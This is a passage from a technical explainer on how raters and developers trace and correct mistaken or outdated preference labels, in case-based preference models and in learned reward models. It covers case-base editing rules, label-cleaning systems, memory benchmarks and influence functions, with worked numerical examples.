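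| Edit | New pair | Tyre pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | long, 2.00 to 1.50 | long, 1.60 to 1.50 |
| Delete case 2 | long, 1.65 to 1.50 | short, 1.50 to 1.05 |
| Relabel case 2 | short, 2.30 to 1.20 | short, 2.40 to 0.70 |
| Add a choice of short | short, 2.50 to 1.50 | long, 1.60 to 1.50 |

If the rater does want full instructions for the tyre, deleting case 2 is the worst edit, because it leaves one verdict wrong and makes another wrong. Relabelling corrects one verdict but makes a different one wrong. Adding a case works here because the new case is too far from the tyre pair to affect its verdict, but it will enter every vote where it is closer than the current fifth case.

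### Four faults and their repairs

The right edit depends on why case 2 misled the model. There are at least four possible reasons, and the rater sees a wrong verdict with case 2 on the list whichever one applies.

| Fault | What the rater might say about case 2 | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | "I clicked the wrong answer." | Relabel the case |
| Changed preference | "I liked long answers then, but I don't now." | Retire the case and add a current one |
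| Limited context | "I want long answers, but only for instructions." | Keep the label and record the context |
| Wrong retrieval | "That's true, but it has nothing to do with this question." | Change how the system measures similarity |

After a slip, relabelling restores a true record. Deletion removes the false vote too, but it throws away what the rater actually thought.

If the rater's preference has changed, relabelling the old case would falsify the record, because the rater did choose the long answer at the time. One edit is also unlikely to be enough, since cases 3, 5 and 6 may date from the same period, and the long answer still wins if the rater retires only case 2.

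Choices that depend on context can look contradictory. In *EgoVeil*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked ten people to record their daily lives with smart glasses and mark what they wanted hidden in the footage. Participants generally accepted computer screens that showed an ordinary desktop, but marked those that showed emails or private conversations. A case base that recorded only "computer screen" would contain conflicting labels even though each label was correct.

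Changing a single label cannot fix wrong retrieval. Case 2 has the right label, but the similarity measure gives it too much weight for the new pair. Its label is the same for every pair, so relabelling cannot remove it from this vote while preserving its support for the long answer about the tyre. Deleting case 2 removes it from both votes, and the model then retrieves a replacement using the same faulty measure.

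*Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* illustrates the problem with the example of a user who asks for a recommendation. Retrieval by semantic similarity returns the user's general remarks about creativity but misses their recent turn towards recording nature sounds. The retrieved remarks contain no errors for the user to correct.

A rater could still limit a case's reach if each case had its own similarity threshold, as in Lu and colleagues' moderation system. With a threshold of 0.85, case 2 would vote on the tyre pair (similarity 0.90) but not on the new pair (0.80). If no other case took its place, the short answer would win by 1.50 to 1.20. This works only if the encoder places the tyre pair closer to case 2 than the new pair. If it places the new pair closer, someone has to change the encoder or the features it compares.

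### Rules for cleaning a case base automatically

Designers of case-based systems have long deleted cases without consulting anyone. The best-known rule, which Dennis Wilson proposed in 1972, deletes every case whose label differs from the labels of most of its nearest neighbours. A repeated version applies the rule until it deletes no more cases.

Delany and Cunningham (2004), in *An Analysis of Case-Base Editing in a Spam Filtering System*, instead deleted cases that caused other cases to get the wrong label, whether or not the deleted case's neighbours agreed with it. Pasquier, Delany and Cunningham (2005), in *Blame-Based Noise Reduction*, compared the two approaches on many data sets and found that the blame-based one generally worked better. When they added artificial noise, however, both were "far from perfect at removing noise".

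For example, suppose a rater chose the long answer for four recipe questions, but the short one for a question about converting cups to grams. Wilson's rule deletes the conversion case because the rater chose the long answer in all the neighbouring cases. A blame-based rule may keep it, since a case that its neighbours always outvote causes no errors. But if the model uses only the nearest case, the conversion case may cause an error on the next recipe question and be blamed for it.

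Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, wanted to know which cases a system could lose without losing the ability to solve problems. They were trying to keep searches fast, as large case bases were slow to search. For a case *c* in a case base *C*, they define

$$\text{Coverage}(c) = \{c' \in C : c \text{ can solve } c'\}, \qquad \text{Reachable}(c) = \{c' \in C : c' \text{ can solve } c\}$$

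where one case solves another if the system can adapt its solution to the other problem. These sets sort the cases into four kinds:

- A *pivotal* case is one that no other case can solve.
- An *auxiliary* case has coverage that lies wholly within the larger coverage of another case that can solve it.
- *Support* cases form a group with the same coverage, so any one of them can stand in for the rest.
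- A *spanning* case links areas that other cases already cover, and becomes necessary only if those cases go.

Their policy, footprint deletion, removes auxiliary cases first, then support cases, then spanning cases, and pivotal cases only as a last resort. They tested it on a system that valued houses, with 50 initial cases, 160 problems and a limit of 75 cases. With footprint deletion, the system could still solve every problem. It could solve 86% with random deletion and 80% with a standard policy that kept the cases that saved the most time.

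We could apply this to preferences by saying that one case solves another if the two are similar enough and the first case's label correctly predicts the second's. The four recipe cases can then solve each other, so three of them are expendable. The conversion case is pivotal, so footprint deletion would delete it last, whereas Wilson's rule would delete it first.

Neither rule distinguishes a case the rater meant from a slip. Smyth and Keane note that pivotal cases are generally outliers, but a slip is often an outlier too, so their policy may protect it. *Competence Driven Case-Base Mining* confirms that footprint deletion is sensitive to noisy cases. A system could use both rules to choose which cases to show the rater, and let the rater decide which to delete.

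Automatic cleaning is especially risky for rare but sincere choices because overall accuracy, the usual measure of success, may not show the loss. If one question in fifty is about conversions, a model that gets all of them wrong can still be 98% accurate, but a rater may care about those questions as much as the common ones, or more. Similarly, Leake and Wilson (2000) say in *Remembering Why to Remember* that coverage is not always a good guide to performance when some problems come up much more often than others.

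Keeping the conversion case may not affect the result. If a new conversion question has a similarity of 0.95 to it and 0.60 to each of the four recipe cases, the long answer wins by 2.40 to 0.95. If the rater adds a second conversion case at 0.95, it replaces one of the recipe cases, and the short answer wins by 1.90 to 1.80.

### Systems that ask for corrections

Few raters will read through hundreds of comparisons looking for slips. Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*, built a system called CINCER that picks out pairs of examples for a person to check. It works with trained classifiers that receive labelled examples one at a time. For each new example *x*, it calculates

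$$\mu = P(\hat{y} \mid x) - P(\tilde{y} \mid x)$$

where *ŷ* is the label that the classifier predicts and *ỹ* is the label that came with the example. In the experiments, CINCER questioned any example for which this margin was 0.2 or more. It then searched the training data for a counter-example, a stored example that has the predicted label and did the most to make the new label look wrong. The person sees the two together and can relabel either or both.

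Earlier systems asked the person to recheck only the new example, so any mistake they missed stayed in the data. Teso and colleagues compared CINCER with one of these systems and with a version of CINCER that dropped the counter-example whenever the person stood by the new label. They randomly corrupted 20% of the training labels in data sets that included newsgroup posts, tumour measurements and handwritten digits. CINCER cleaned between 33% and 80% more examples than the alternatives. It found about 75% of the wrong labels, against 50% for other methods, and only about 5% of its questions involved no wrong label. Relabelling counter-examples also led to better predictions than dropping them.

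These errors were random slips, and each had a correct label to restore. If a rater's taste had changed, CINCER would show the rater the same question even though both labels were sincere. The side-by-side display would still be useful, because a rater who sees two of their choices in conflict can say whether one was a slip or the circumstances differed.

Teso and colleagues also found that the nearest neighbour made a worse counter-example than one they selected with influence functions. This probably doesn't apply to a vote among five cases, where only the nearest cases directly influence the verdict.

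Other systems store each correction as a new case and leave the old ones as they are. Yin and Leake, in *Capturing LLM Cases for RAG Reuse*, describe a method of this kind called Prior Response and Interaction Memory (PRIM), which they presented in August 2026. It works as follows:

1. Find the most similar earlier question and put it in the prompt, along with the language model's answer and the feedback on that answer.
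2. Ask the model the new question.
3. Tell it only whether its answer was correct.
4. If the answer was wrong, ask the model to explain why.
5. Store the whole exchange as a case.

A variant gives the model a second attempt after a wrong answer and stores the exchange only if one of the attempts succeeds.

Yin and Leake tested six language models on 1,985 multiple-choice questions in history, science and mathematics. With one round of feedback, accuracy rose in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and subject, but the change was statistically significant in only four. Phi-4 gained the most, rising from 78.8% to 90.9% in mathematics. After a second attempt, accuracy rose significantly further in three combinations and fell slightly in six others.

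For choices between two answers, such minimal feedback would be enough for a label, since "incorrect" means that the rater preferred the other answer. But the experiment doesn't show how much the feedback contributed, because Yin and Leake did not test stored answers without it. In one of their examples, a stored case helped with a question about the same historical passage, probably because it already contained an analysis of that passage.

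Wang and Zhang's EgoVeil, from November 2026, comes closest to a preference memory that its owner can review. It decides whether to mask each part of a video, keep it visible or ask the wearer. A language model describes what the part shows, and the system retrieves up to three similar decisions that the wearer has already confirmed. A reward model then scores "mask" and "keep", and the system asks the wearer if the scores are close. The wearer can also check and correct the automatic decisions, and every confirmed or corrected decision goes into the memory.

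Before storing a decision, EgoVeil compares it with the three most similar records, and a language model classifies how they relate. If the new decision repeats an old preference, it replaces the old record. If the contexts differ, both records stay active. If the two conflict, the system keeps the old record but marks it inactive, which excludes it from retrieval. These rules distinguish a preference that has changed from one that applies only in certain contexts, though a classification error could deactivate a choice the wearer still stands by.

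Wang and Zhang tested the reward model on each of ten users after training it on the other nine. Each test started with an empty memory. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on "mask" and "keep", was 91.93%, compared with 76.17% for the same reward model without the wearer's memory. However, on average, only 58% of the areas the system masked were ones the wearer wanted hidden.

When the system queried the 5% of decisions with the closest scores, 39.64% of them would otherwise have been wrong, compared with 15.94% of decisions picked at random. A case-based preference model could similarly use close votes among its cases to choose which decisions to query. In EgoVeil, the retrieved records are input to the reward model rather than votes, so the wearer can inspect and correct the memory without knowing exactly what effect a correction will have.

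### Stored preferences that don't reach the decision

A correction is useful only if the system finds it when it next matters. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Bother Me Again?* with a benchmark, MemPABench. An AI assistant works for four simulated users over 99 sessions each and has to learn how they like to be helped, such as whether they want unrequested reminders. The users express their preferences only by reacting to what the assistant does. Some preferences differ between work and private life, and five of each user's preferences change along the way.

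The table gives percentages averaged over four language models. A preference counts towards "both contexts" only if the assistant gets it right both at work and in private life, and towards "before and after" only if the assistant gets it right both before and after a change.

| Memory | Correct preference | Both contexts | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 21.8 | 11.2 |
| Retrieval of raw messages | 49.9 | 20.8 | 15.0 |
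| Mem0 | 50.0 | 22.2 | 14.2 |
| MemOS | 50.0 | 19.9 | 10.8 |
| One file, read in full | 59.2 | 14.4 | 25.4 |

Random guessing would score 45.2% in the first column. The three systems that retrieve selected memories did no better there than an assistant with no memory. When Li and colleagues told the assistant the correct preference outright, it scored between 96% and 100%, so the main difficulty was getting the preference to the assistant.

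They then examined what information the assistant had when it made a decision. The retrieval systems had supplied an applicable preference in 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the file. In one example, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder. All the systems had stored the objection, but retrieval of raw messages returned the reminder but not the objection.

A case base can avoid that failure because it stores both answers and the choice in one record, so finding the case also finds the label. It has no such protection against applying a preference from one context in another. The file kept up with changes better than the other systems but was worse at keeping work and private life apart. For 26.9% of the preferences that differed between the two, the assistant applied one context's setting to both. A vote would make the same error if the encoder placed work emails and family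 messages close together.

### What remains after a deletion

Deletion raises the opposite problem, because the system must no longer find the information anywhere. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed 135 requests to forget something in 50 synthetic conversations and tested six memory systems, along with language models that read the whole conversation. To pass, a system had to forget the requested information, resist attempts to draw it out, still be able to learn similar facts, and keep unrelated memories. No system passed on more than 1.5% of the requests.

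That test is strict because a single wrong answer fails the whole request, but the separate scores were also poor. With the language model GPT-5.6-Luna, Mem0 recalled 89.7% of the target facts when it had not been asked to forget them, but passed only 8.5% of the questions that checked whether it had forgotten. LangMem passed 37.9% of those questions but scored only 20.0% on keeping unrelated facts, some of which it had never recalled reliably. The systems did better when asked to replace a fact with a new one. With the two stronger language models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time, but the old value often resurfaced under further questioning.

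Many of the systems could not act on the request. The simplest stored the request as another message alongside the information it was supposed to remove. Another condensed each stretch of conversation into notes that it never edited. Xie and colleagues point out that a system may hold the same information as raw messages, extracted facts and compressed notes, so deleting one copy leaves the others.

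A delete button on a case is less ambiguous than a request in conversation, but it too can leave copies of the case's information behind. Suppose a language model has read cases 2, 3, 5 and 6 and written a profile of the rater that includes "prefers detailed answers". If the rater deletes all four cases, a pure vote will no longer use them. But if the system also puts the profile in a prompt, the old choices will still affect its predictions. They can also remain in duplicates, in saved verdicts, and in an encoder trained on the rater's labels.

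To delete a case completely, the system has to record which cases went into each summary and rewrite the summary when one of them is deleted. The new summary may still contain a sentence from the old one if the remaining cases support it. A developer can check the deletion by building a second system from scratch without the deleted case and comparing the two. If the systems decide by vote, with a fixed encoder and fixed settings, they should agree exactly.

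### Helping a rater to edit well

Each correction takes effort, because the rater has to read all five cases and decide which of the four faults applies. Teso and colleagues acknowledge that CINCER could annoy people with too many questions. Wang and Zhang took their users' responses from existing annotations, so they could count the requests but not measure how tiresome people would find them. Asking only about close votes would save effort, but it would miss errors where the vote was lopsided, including those where many common choices outvote a rare one.

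Raters may also contradict their own corrections. A rater who relabels case 2 to get a short answer about eggs may change it back a week later to get full instructions for the tyre. If the system keeps only the latest label, each correction will continue to undo the other. With a history of the edits, the system could detect the reversal and prompt the rater to say whether the choice holds only for some kinds of question.

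*EvoMemState* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a memory that works somewhat like this. It keeps every original fact, records when and where the fact applies, and links it to any fact that supersedes or conflicts with it. When the system retrieves one fact, it also retrieves the facts linked to it. Three existing systems examined in the paper failed to retrieve all the relevant memories in 58% to 62% of cases. Even with all the relevant memories, the language model answered only about half of the questions correctly.

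EgoVeil and EvoMemState both keep outdated records, which makes it possible to undo a mistake. But a rater who deletes a comparison because it contains something private wants it permanently removed. The interface should therefore offer two commands, one that retires a case but keeps its record, and one that erases the case, its history and everything the system derived from it.

Some raters will edit the cases just to get the verdict they want, and relabelling case 2 is the quickest way to do it. The explanation would still describe the vote faithfully, but it would show three choices of short, including one the rater never made. Adding a choice of short for the new pair gives the same verdict and keeps the record accurate, so an interface could offer that by default and reserve relabelling for correcting mistaken labels.

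Teso and colleagues warn that fine-grained control over the data would also help a malicious editor, but they expect people who benefit from good predictions to be honest. This expectation is reasonable for a rater who edits their own cases, but less so if several people share a case base and each can rewrite the precedents that apply to the others.

A preview would let the rater see the side effects of an edit before saving it. If verdicts are decided by a vote, the system can recompute the verdict on every past pair whose neighbours would change and list the verdicts that would differ. A rater about to relabel case 2 would see that the tyre verdict changes too. This preview is exact for past pairs, but it predicts the effect on future pairs only if the rater keeps asking similar questions. Smyth and Keane make the same assumption when they estimate coverage. If a language model produces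 the verdicts, the system has to run it again on each pair, several times if its answers vary, and the rater gets an estimate.

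## Tracing and correcting errors in a learned reward model

When a case-based model bases a verdict on five stored choices, a rater can see what an edit will do before saving it. A learned reward model uses its parameters to score an answer, not stored choices. If it scores a long answer above a short one and the rater disagrees, someone has to find out which training comparisons raised the long answer's score, and then change the parameters.

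The direct way to find out whether a comparison affected a score is to leave it out, train the model again and see whether the score changes. Testing each of 15,000 comparisons this way takes 15,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the results of all those runs from a single trained model.

### Estimating the effect of one comparison

Write θ for the model's parameters, ℓ_j(θ) for the Bradley–Terry loss on comparison *j*, and *L*(θ) for the average loss over all *n* comparisons. Training looks for the parameters θ\* at which *L* is lowest. Now give comparison *j* a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises *L*(θ) + εℓ_j(θ). At the new minimum θ_ε the gradient is zero:

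$$\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell_j(\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 shows how fast the parameters move:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell_j = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell_j(\theta^{*})$$

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *L*. Each comparison has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so deleting one means setting ε = −1/*n*. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested this standard formula on neural networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*.

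For a reward model, the gradient has a simple form. Let *p_j* be the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, and let δ_j be the gradient of the chosen answer's score minus the gradient of the rejected answer's score. Then ∇ℓ_j = −(1 − *p_j*)δ_j. If *M* is the score gap between two new answers and δ_new is its gradient, deleting comparison *j* changes the gap by about

$$\Delta M \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,(1-p_j)\;\delta_{\text{new}}^{\top} H^{-1}\,\delta_j$$

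- The factor 1/*n* makes any one comparison matter less in a larger training set.
- The factor 1 − *p_j* measures how much the recorded choice surprises the model. It is 0.01 for a choice that the model predicts with 99% probability and 0.90 for one that it gives only a 10% chance. Wrong labels often contradict the other data, so they tend to have a large factor.
- The two δ terms measure similarity. Two comparisons count as similar when the same change in the parameters would widen both score gaps, whether or not their prompts have anything in common.
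- The inverse Hessian adjusts for the rest of the data. If many comparisons already pin down some combination of parameters, deleting one of them moves it very little.

The result looks like a similarity-weighted vote, but it includes all *n* comparisons. The similarities also come from the trained model, so they depend on the labels under investigation.

### A fit small enough to check by hand

The six labels of the running example are enough to fit a reward model with one parameter, *w*, which is the score of the longer answer. The shorter answer scores 0. The rater chose the longer answer four times and the shorter one twice, so the loss is lowest when σ(*w*) = 4/6, which gives *w* = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The fitted model predicts that the rater will choose the longer answer with probability 66.7%.

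Deleting one choice of long leaves three against two. The refitted weight is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405, a change of −0.288. The influence function gets close to this without refitting. The Hessian is σ(*w*)(1 − σ(*w*)) = 2/9, the gradient for a choice of long is −1/3, and the estimated change is

$$\frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{9}{2}\cdot\left(-\frac{1}{3}\right) = -0.25$$

The estimate falls short because it assumes that the loss keeps the same curvature as the weight moves. Larger edits make the error worse:

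| Edit | Weight after refitting | Weight by influence estimate | Chance of long after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0.693 | 66.7% |
| Delete one choice of long | 0.405 | 0.443 | 60.0% |
| Delete two choices of long | 0 | 0.193 | 50.0% |
| Relabel one choice of long as short | 0 | −0.057 | 50.0% |
| Add one choice of short | 0.288 | 0.193 | 57.1% |

After the relabelling, a refitted model has no preference, whereas the estimate wrongly implies a slight preference for short answers.

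The bigger difference from a case base is that each edit changes a weight that applies to every pair of answers. Deleting a choice about eggs lowers the chance of the long answer from 66.7% to 60% for the eggs, for the bicycle tyre and for a question about tax law. If the score instead grew in proportion to length, the deletion would most affect pairs with the greatest difference in length, whatever their topic. For a gap of three units, the chance of the long answer would fall from 88.9% to 77.1%. In the vote, deleting case 2 changed the tyre verdict but had no effect on pairs for which that case was not retrieved.

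This small model also can't identify a mistaken click. All four choices of the long answer have the same gradient and therefore the same influence, so if the rater misclicked in case 2 and meant the other three, the calculation doesn't distinguish case 2 from the rest. A larger model has more features and could separate them, but only if the mistaken choice differs from the intended ones in a feature the model has learned.

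### Finding biased labels among 15,000 comparisons

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used this method to look for bad labels in the data behind a large reward model. Instead of explaining one verdict, they measured the effect of each training comparison on the total loss over a small set of trusted comparisons, the *validation set*:

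$$I_{\text{val}}(j) = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta^{*})^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_j(\theta^{*})$$

A positive value means giving comparison *j* more weight would make the model worse on the trusted set. In the six-label fit, if the only trusted comparison is one in which the rater chose short, each choice of long scores +1 and each choice of short scores −2, so the four choices of long are the suspected errors.

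Min and colleagues built their reward model from Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, by training about 42 million added weights. Even for those weights alone, the Hessian is too large to invert exactly, so they used an approximation that needs only products between gradients. They also compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 comparisons, computing and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds.

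The training data were 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset in which people judged how helpful an assistant's answers were. In one experiment, Min and colleagues reversed 6.56% of the labels, about 980, to favour the longer answer. In another, they reversed 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic answer, which flattered or agreed with the user. They then checked whether the reversed labels had the highest influence scores.

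The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen planted error ranks above a randomly chosen untouched comparison, so random ranking would give 0.5. The influence scores reached an AUC of 0.8 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, while other ranking methods, including distance to the nearest trusted comparisons, reached about 0.6. At the same false-alarm rate, the influence scores also detected more planted errors than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro did when asked which answer was more helpful. The advantage over GPT-4o was 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy.

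Planted errors follow a rule that the experimenters chose, so the test on untouched data is more informative. Min and colleagues asked people to check the labels on the 100 real comparisons that their length test ranked as most harmful, and on 100 random ones.

| Comparisons checked | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspect | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

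The list of suspect labels is useful for deciding what a person should check first, because a reviewer who starts with it finds more than three times as many mistakes for the same effort. But 38 of the labels on it were correct, so a program that reversed them all would have introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected.

The trusted set determines what counts as an error. For the length test, it contained 2,629 comparisons in which the chosen answer was helpful and short, so a sincere choice of a long answer can look like a mistake. Min and colleagues found that as few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough if they matched the purpose and came from the same source as the training data. With trusted comparisons from a different public dataset, the AUC fell to 0.620. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), which uses a related method to score training episodes in reinforcement learning,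 reports the same sensitivity to the quality of the validation set.

For one rater, this means collecting perhaps 50 choices that the rater has checked and still stands by. Choices pooled from other people would not work, because using them would flag the ways this rater differs from everyone else.

Min and colleagues also tried correcting a labelling policy instead of individual labels. They simulated an expert, Alice, who had labelled 432 comparisons, and a non-expert, Bob, who had labelled 8,218 by giving the wrong weights to correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They used influence scores to find which of Bob's labels hurt the model on Alice's comparisons, then used those scores in a simple classifier to adjust his weights. Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8% and the reward model's accuracy by 2.2%. However, both labellers were formulas that used identical scores for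 the four qualities, and real people would disagree about those scores as well as the weights.

### How far to trust the estimates

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it. Logistic regression and the one-parameter fit have a single minimum, but deep networks do not. Basu and colleagues compared influence estimates with retraining on image classifiers and a small network for classifying flowers. They measured how closely the two methods agreed in ranking the training examples, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

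For a network with one hidden layer trained on flower data, agreement was 0.97, but it fell to 0.51 without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered agreement from 0.82 to 0.56. On handwritten digits, agreement was 0.87 for a small network and 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50, both for the test image with the highest loss. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, agreement was below 0.15.

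Part of the problem was retraining, the standard against which influence estimates were checked. When Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet model for two more passes through the complete data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. Changes of that size can easily hide the effect of leaving out one photograph. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, re-examined these experiments and the procedures for validating influence estimates because the reason for the fragility was still unclear.

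Two years later, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) introduced a more accurate method. It fixes every source of randomness in training, such as the starting parameters and data order, so that the same data always produce the same model. It then differentiates backwards through every training step, which gives the exact influence of each example without assuming that training reached a minimum. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, their predictions of an image classifier's losses had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

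The predictions get worse as more data are removed, for the same reason as in the table of edits to the six-label fit. The method also requires a smooth training procedure, in which small changes to the data have proportionate effects, and many standard procedures have to be modified. Tracing each verdict takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so tracing 200 verdicts would take as much as 600 to 1,000 training runs.

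*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation required. One backward pass through training can measure a weighted mixture of many verdicts as easily as a single verdict, so the method uses a few informative mixtures to estimate the individual influences. In the paper's tests on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters, it beat the available alternatives when given the same amount of compute.

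Earlier methods failed on Gemma-2B, while Min and colleagues succeeded despite also relying on an approximation, because their test was easier. They only needed suspect labels to rank high on average, measured against hundreds or thousands of trusted comparisons, whereas the Gemma-2B test required predicting how one model's loss on one input would change. An influence score may therefore be good enough to suggest which labels to check and still be a poor guide to what deleting one of them will do.

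Such methods can also find examples that are similar in format rather than content. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false, multiple choice and structured data, and measured how closely the gradients aligned, with 0 meaning no alignment. Different benchmarks in the same format scored about 0.4, while the same questions in different kinds of format scored about 0. A rater who asks why the model preferred one answer could therefore be shown comparisons that share only its use of bullet points.

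Kim and colleagues studied methods that compare raw gradients without the Hessian, and did not include reward models. A reward model's loss subtracts one answer's gradient from the other's, which should cancel some of the formatting that both answers share, but not a difference such as bullet points in only the chosen answer. Near-duplicates are also a problem, since *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that redundant examples and distractors both lower performance. Deleting one of ten almost identical choices changes little, even if the ten together created the preference.

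### Rules that no single comparison explains

Sometimes the fault is a general tendency, such as favouring confident answers, to which thousands of comparisons each contributed a little. The fault may also come from outside the comparisons. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) points out that a reward model usually starts from an existing language model, and can inherit and amplify signals in it that are unrelated to preference. Searching the rater's choices cannot reveal the origin of a fault inherited this way.

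An audit can instead describe the habit in words. In *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025) had a language model read chosen and rejected answers and propose concepts that might separate them, such as clarity or expertise. For each new pair, the model records +1 if the first answer fits a concept better, −1 if the second does, and 0 if they are equal. A logistic regression learns to predict the choices from these values. Each concept's weight is the sum of a part shared by all domains and a part specific to one domain, so safety can matter in one domain and hardly at all in recipes.

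The study used a regression to explain choices made by humans, nine language-model judges and two reward models in eight subject areas. The regression predicted about 70% of the reward models' choices between two answers, compared with 78% to 85% for the language-model judges.

Calderon and colleagues also tested whether the concepts mattered to the models. They told a language model to write answers that followed the four concepts with the largest weights for a given judge, and had that judge compare these with ordinary answers. When one language model wrote the answers, the reward model QRM preferred the guided answers to ordinary ones 55.1% of the time, but did so only 44.1% of the time for answers that followed random concepts. With another language model, the figures were 50.1% and 36.0%. The guided answers did clearly better than those that followed random concepts, but barely better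 than ordinary answers. Calderon and colleagues warn that their method doesn't establish what causes a preference.

A rater can quickly dispute a statement like "this model rewards confidence" because it takes far less reading than a list of comparisons. But the regression only imitates the reward model, so changing a weight in the regression would not change the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the reward model on features that a language model then describes in words. One feature responds to calculation and programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy. A developer could in principle adjust the weight of such a feature if its description is accurate.

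Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, took a different approach and measured which comparisons a reward model learns only by heart. They trained the same model 25 times on different subsets of the data, so that each comparison was present in 20 runs and absent from 5. Its *counterfactual memorisation* is

$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{in training}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{held out}\,]$$

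where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. A comparison that gets 0.90 when the model has trained on it and 0.40 when it has not scores 0.50. The data were 57,900 comparisons from PRISM and 137,000 from a second set. Verhoeven and colleagues held out all of a user's choices together, so the held-out figure shows how well the model predicts somebody it has never encountered.

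The models carried over to new users a preference for longer and more compliant answers, and had to memorise the exceptions. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised comparisons included ones where the user chose a very short answer, sometimes a single word. The models also learned incidental features of the data collection, such as the style of the particular chatbot that wrote an answer.

The models also became very confident about choices where users had a strong preference, but only after training on those choices. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste of capacity, since a good model would recognise clear cases without having seen them and memorise the difficult ones. The training procedure for PRISM used the strength of each preference, which may explain part of the effect, but the same pattern appeared in the second dataset, where training did not use preference strength.

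These are associations, and the estimates are noisy because each comparison has only five held-out runs. Even so, they suggest a risk in correcting labels. If a rater relabels a comparison in favour of the short answer and the developer retrains, the model may memorise the new label and still prefer long answers everywhere else. The repair would look successful if the developer checked only the corrected comparison, so the developer has to check similar comparisons that were not in the training data.

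### Recovering cases from a trained network

If a network's decision could be rewritten as a sum over its training cases, a learned model could offer the same kind of explanation as a vote. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, show when this works. They take the vector φ(*x*) that the trained network produces for an input just before it scores the options. On these vectors they fit an ordinary linear regression that predicts the recorded return *r_i*(*a*) of each option *a* in each training case *i*. The fitted score is then exactly

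$$\hat{Q}(x,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i(x)\, r_i(a), \qquad \alpha_i(x) = \phi(x_i)^{\top} G^{-1} \phi(x)$$

where *G* is the sum of φ(*x_i*)φ(*x_i*)ᵀ over all training cases. The coefficient α_i(*x*) says how much case *i* counts for the new input. Multiplying it by the difference in return between two options shows which of them the case supports, and how strongly.

For the six-label fit, let φ = 1 for "long minus short" in every case, with a return difference of +1 if the rater chose long and −1 if the rater chose short. Then *G* = 6, every coefficient is 1/6, and the margin is (4 − 2)/6 = 1/3 in favour of long. The one-parameter model is therefore a vote in which all six choices count equally.

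Three conditions limit what such a list can explain. First, the vectors must vary in every dimension, which requires at least as many cases as the vector has numbers. A rater with 200 comparisons would have too few for a vector of 4,000 numbers, although Yan and colleagues also derive a regularised version for when there are too few cases. Second, the coefficients must not be negative if they are to be read as relevance. Third, the regression must agree with the network. It is certain to agree when its winning option leads by more than twice the largest error in its scores, because errors in the scores of the winner and its rival then cannot reverse their order.

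In an artificial task where the true case contributions were known, the recovered contributions had a correlation of 0.60 with them, while influence functions and two other methods had correlations of about zero. On three tasks based on real data, the guarantee of agreement held for 95.5% of inputs for electricity bidding, 91.9% for income and 79.9% for credit default. But all 250 bidding inputs that Yan and colleagues checked had some negative coefficients.

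A negative coefficient means that a case counts against the option that did well in it. With pairs of answers, this can be harmless, because swapping the order of a stored pair reverses both the coefficient and the label. It is a problem if the stored pair closely resembles the new one. The rater would then read, "you chose the long answer in a similar situation, and that is a reason to predict the short one." The sum would be correct, but nobody would accept the case as a precedent.

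Yan and colleagues did not test preference models, and their method provides no way to correct one. Deleting a case from the sum changes the regression but not the network, so the network's vectors would still reflect the deleted case. A trained encoder's vectors likewise still reflect a case after a rater deletes it from a vote.

### Five ways to repair the model

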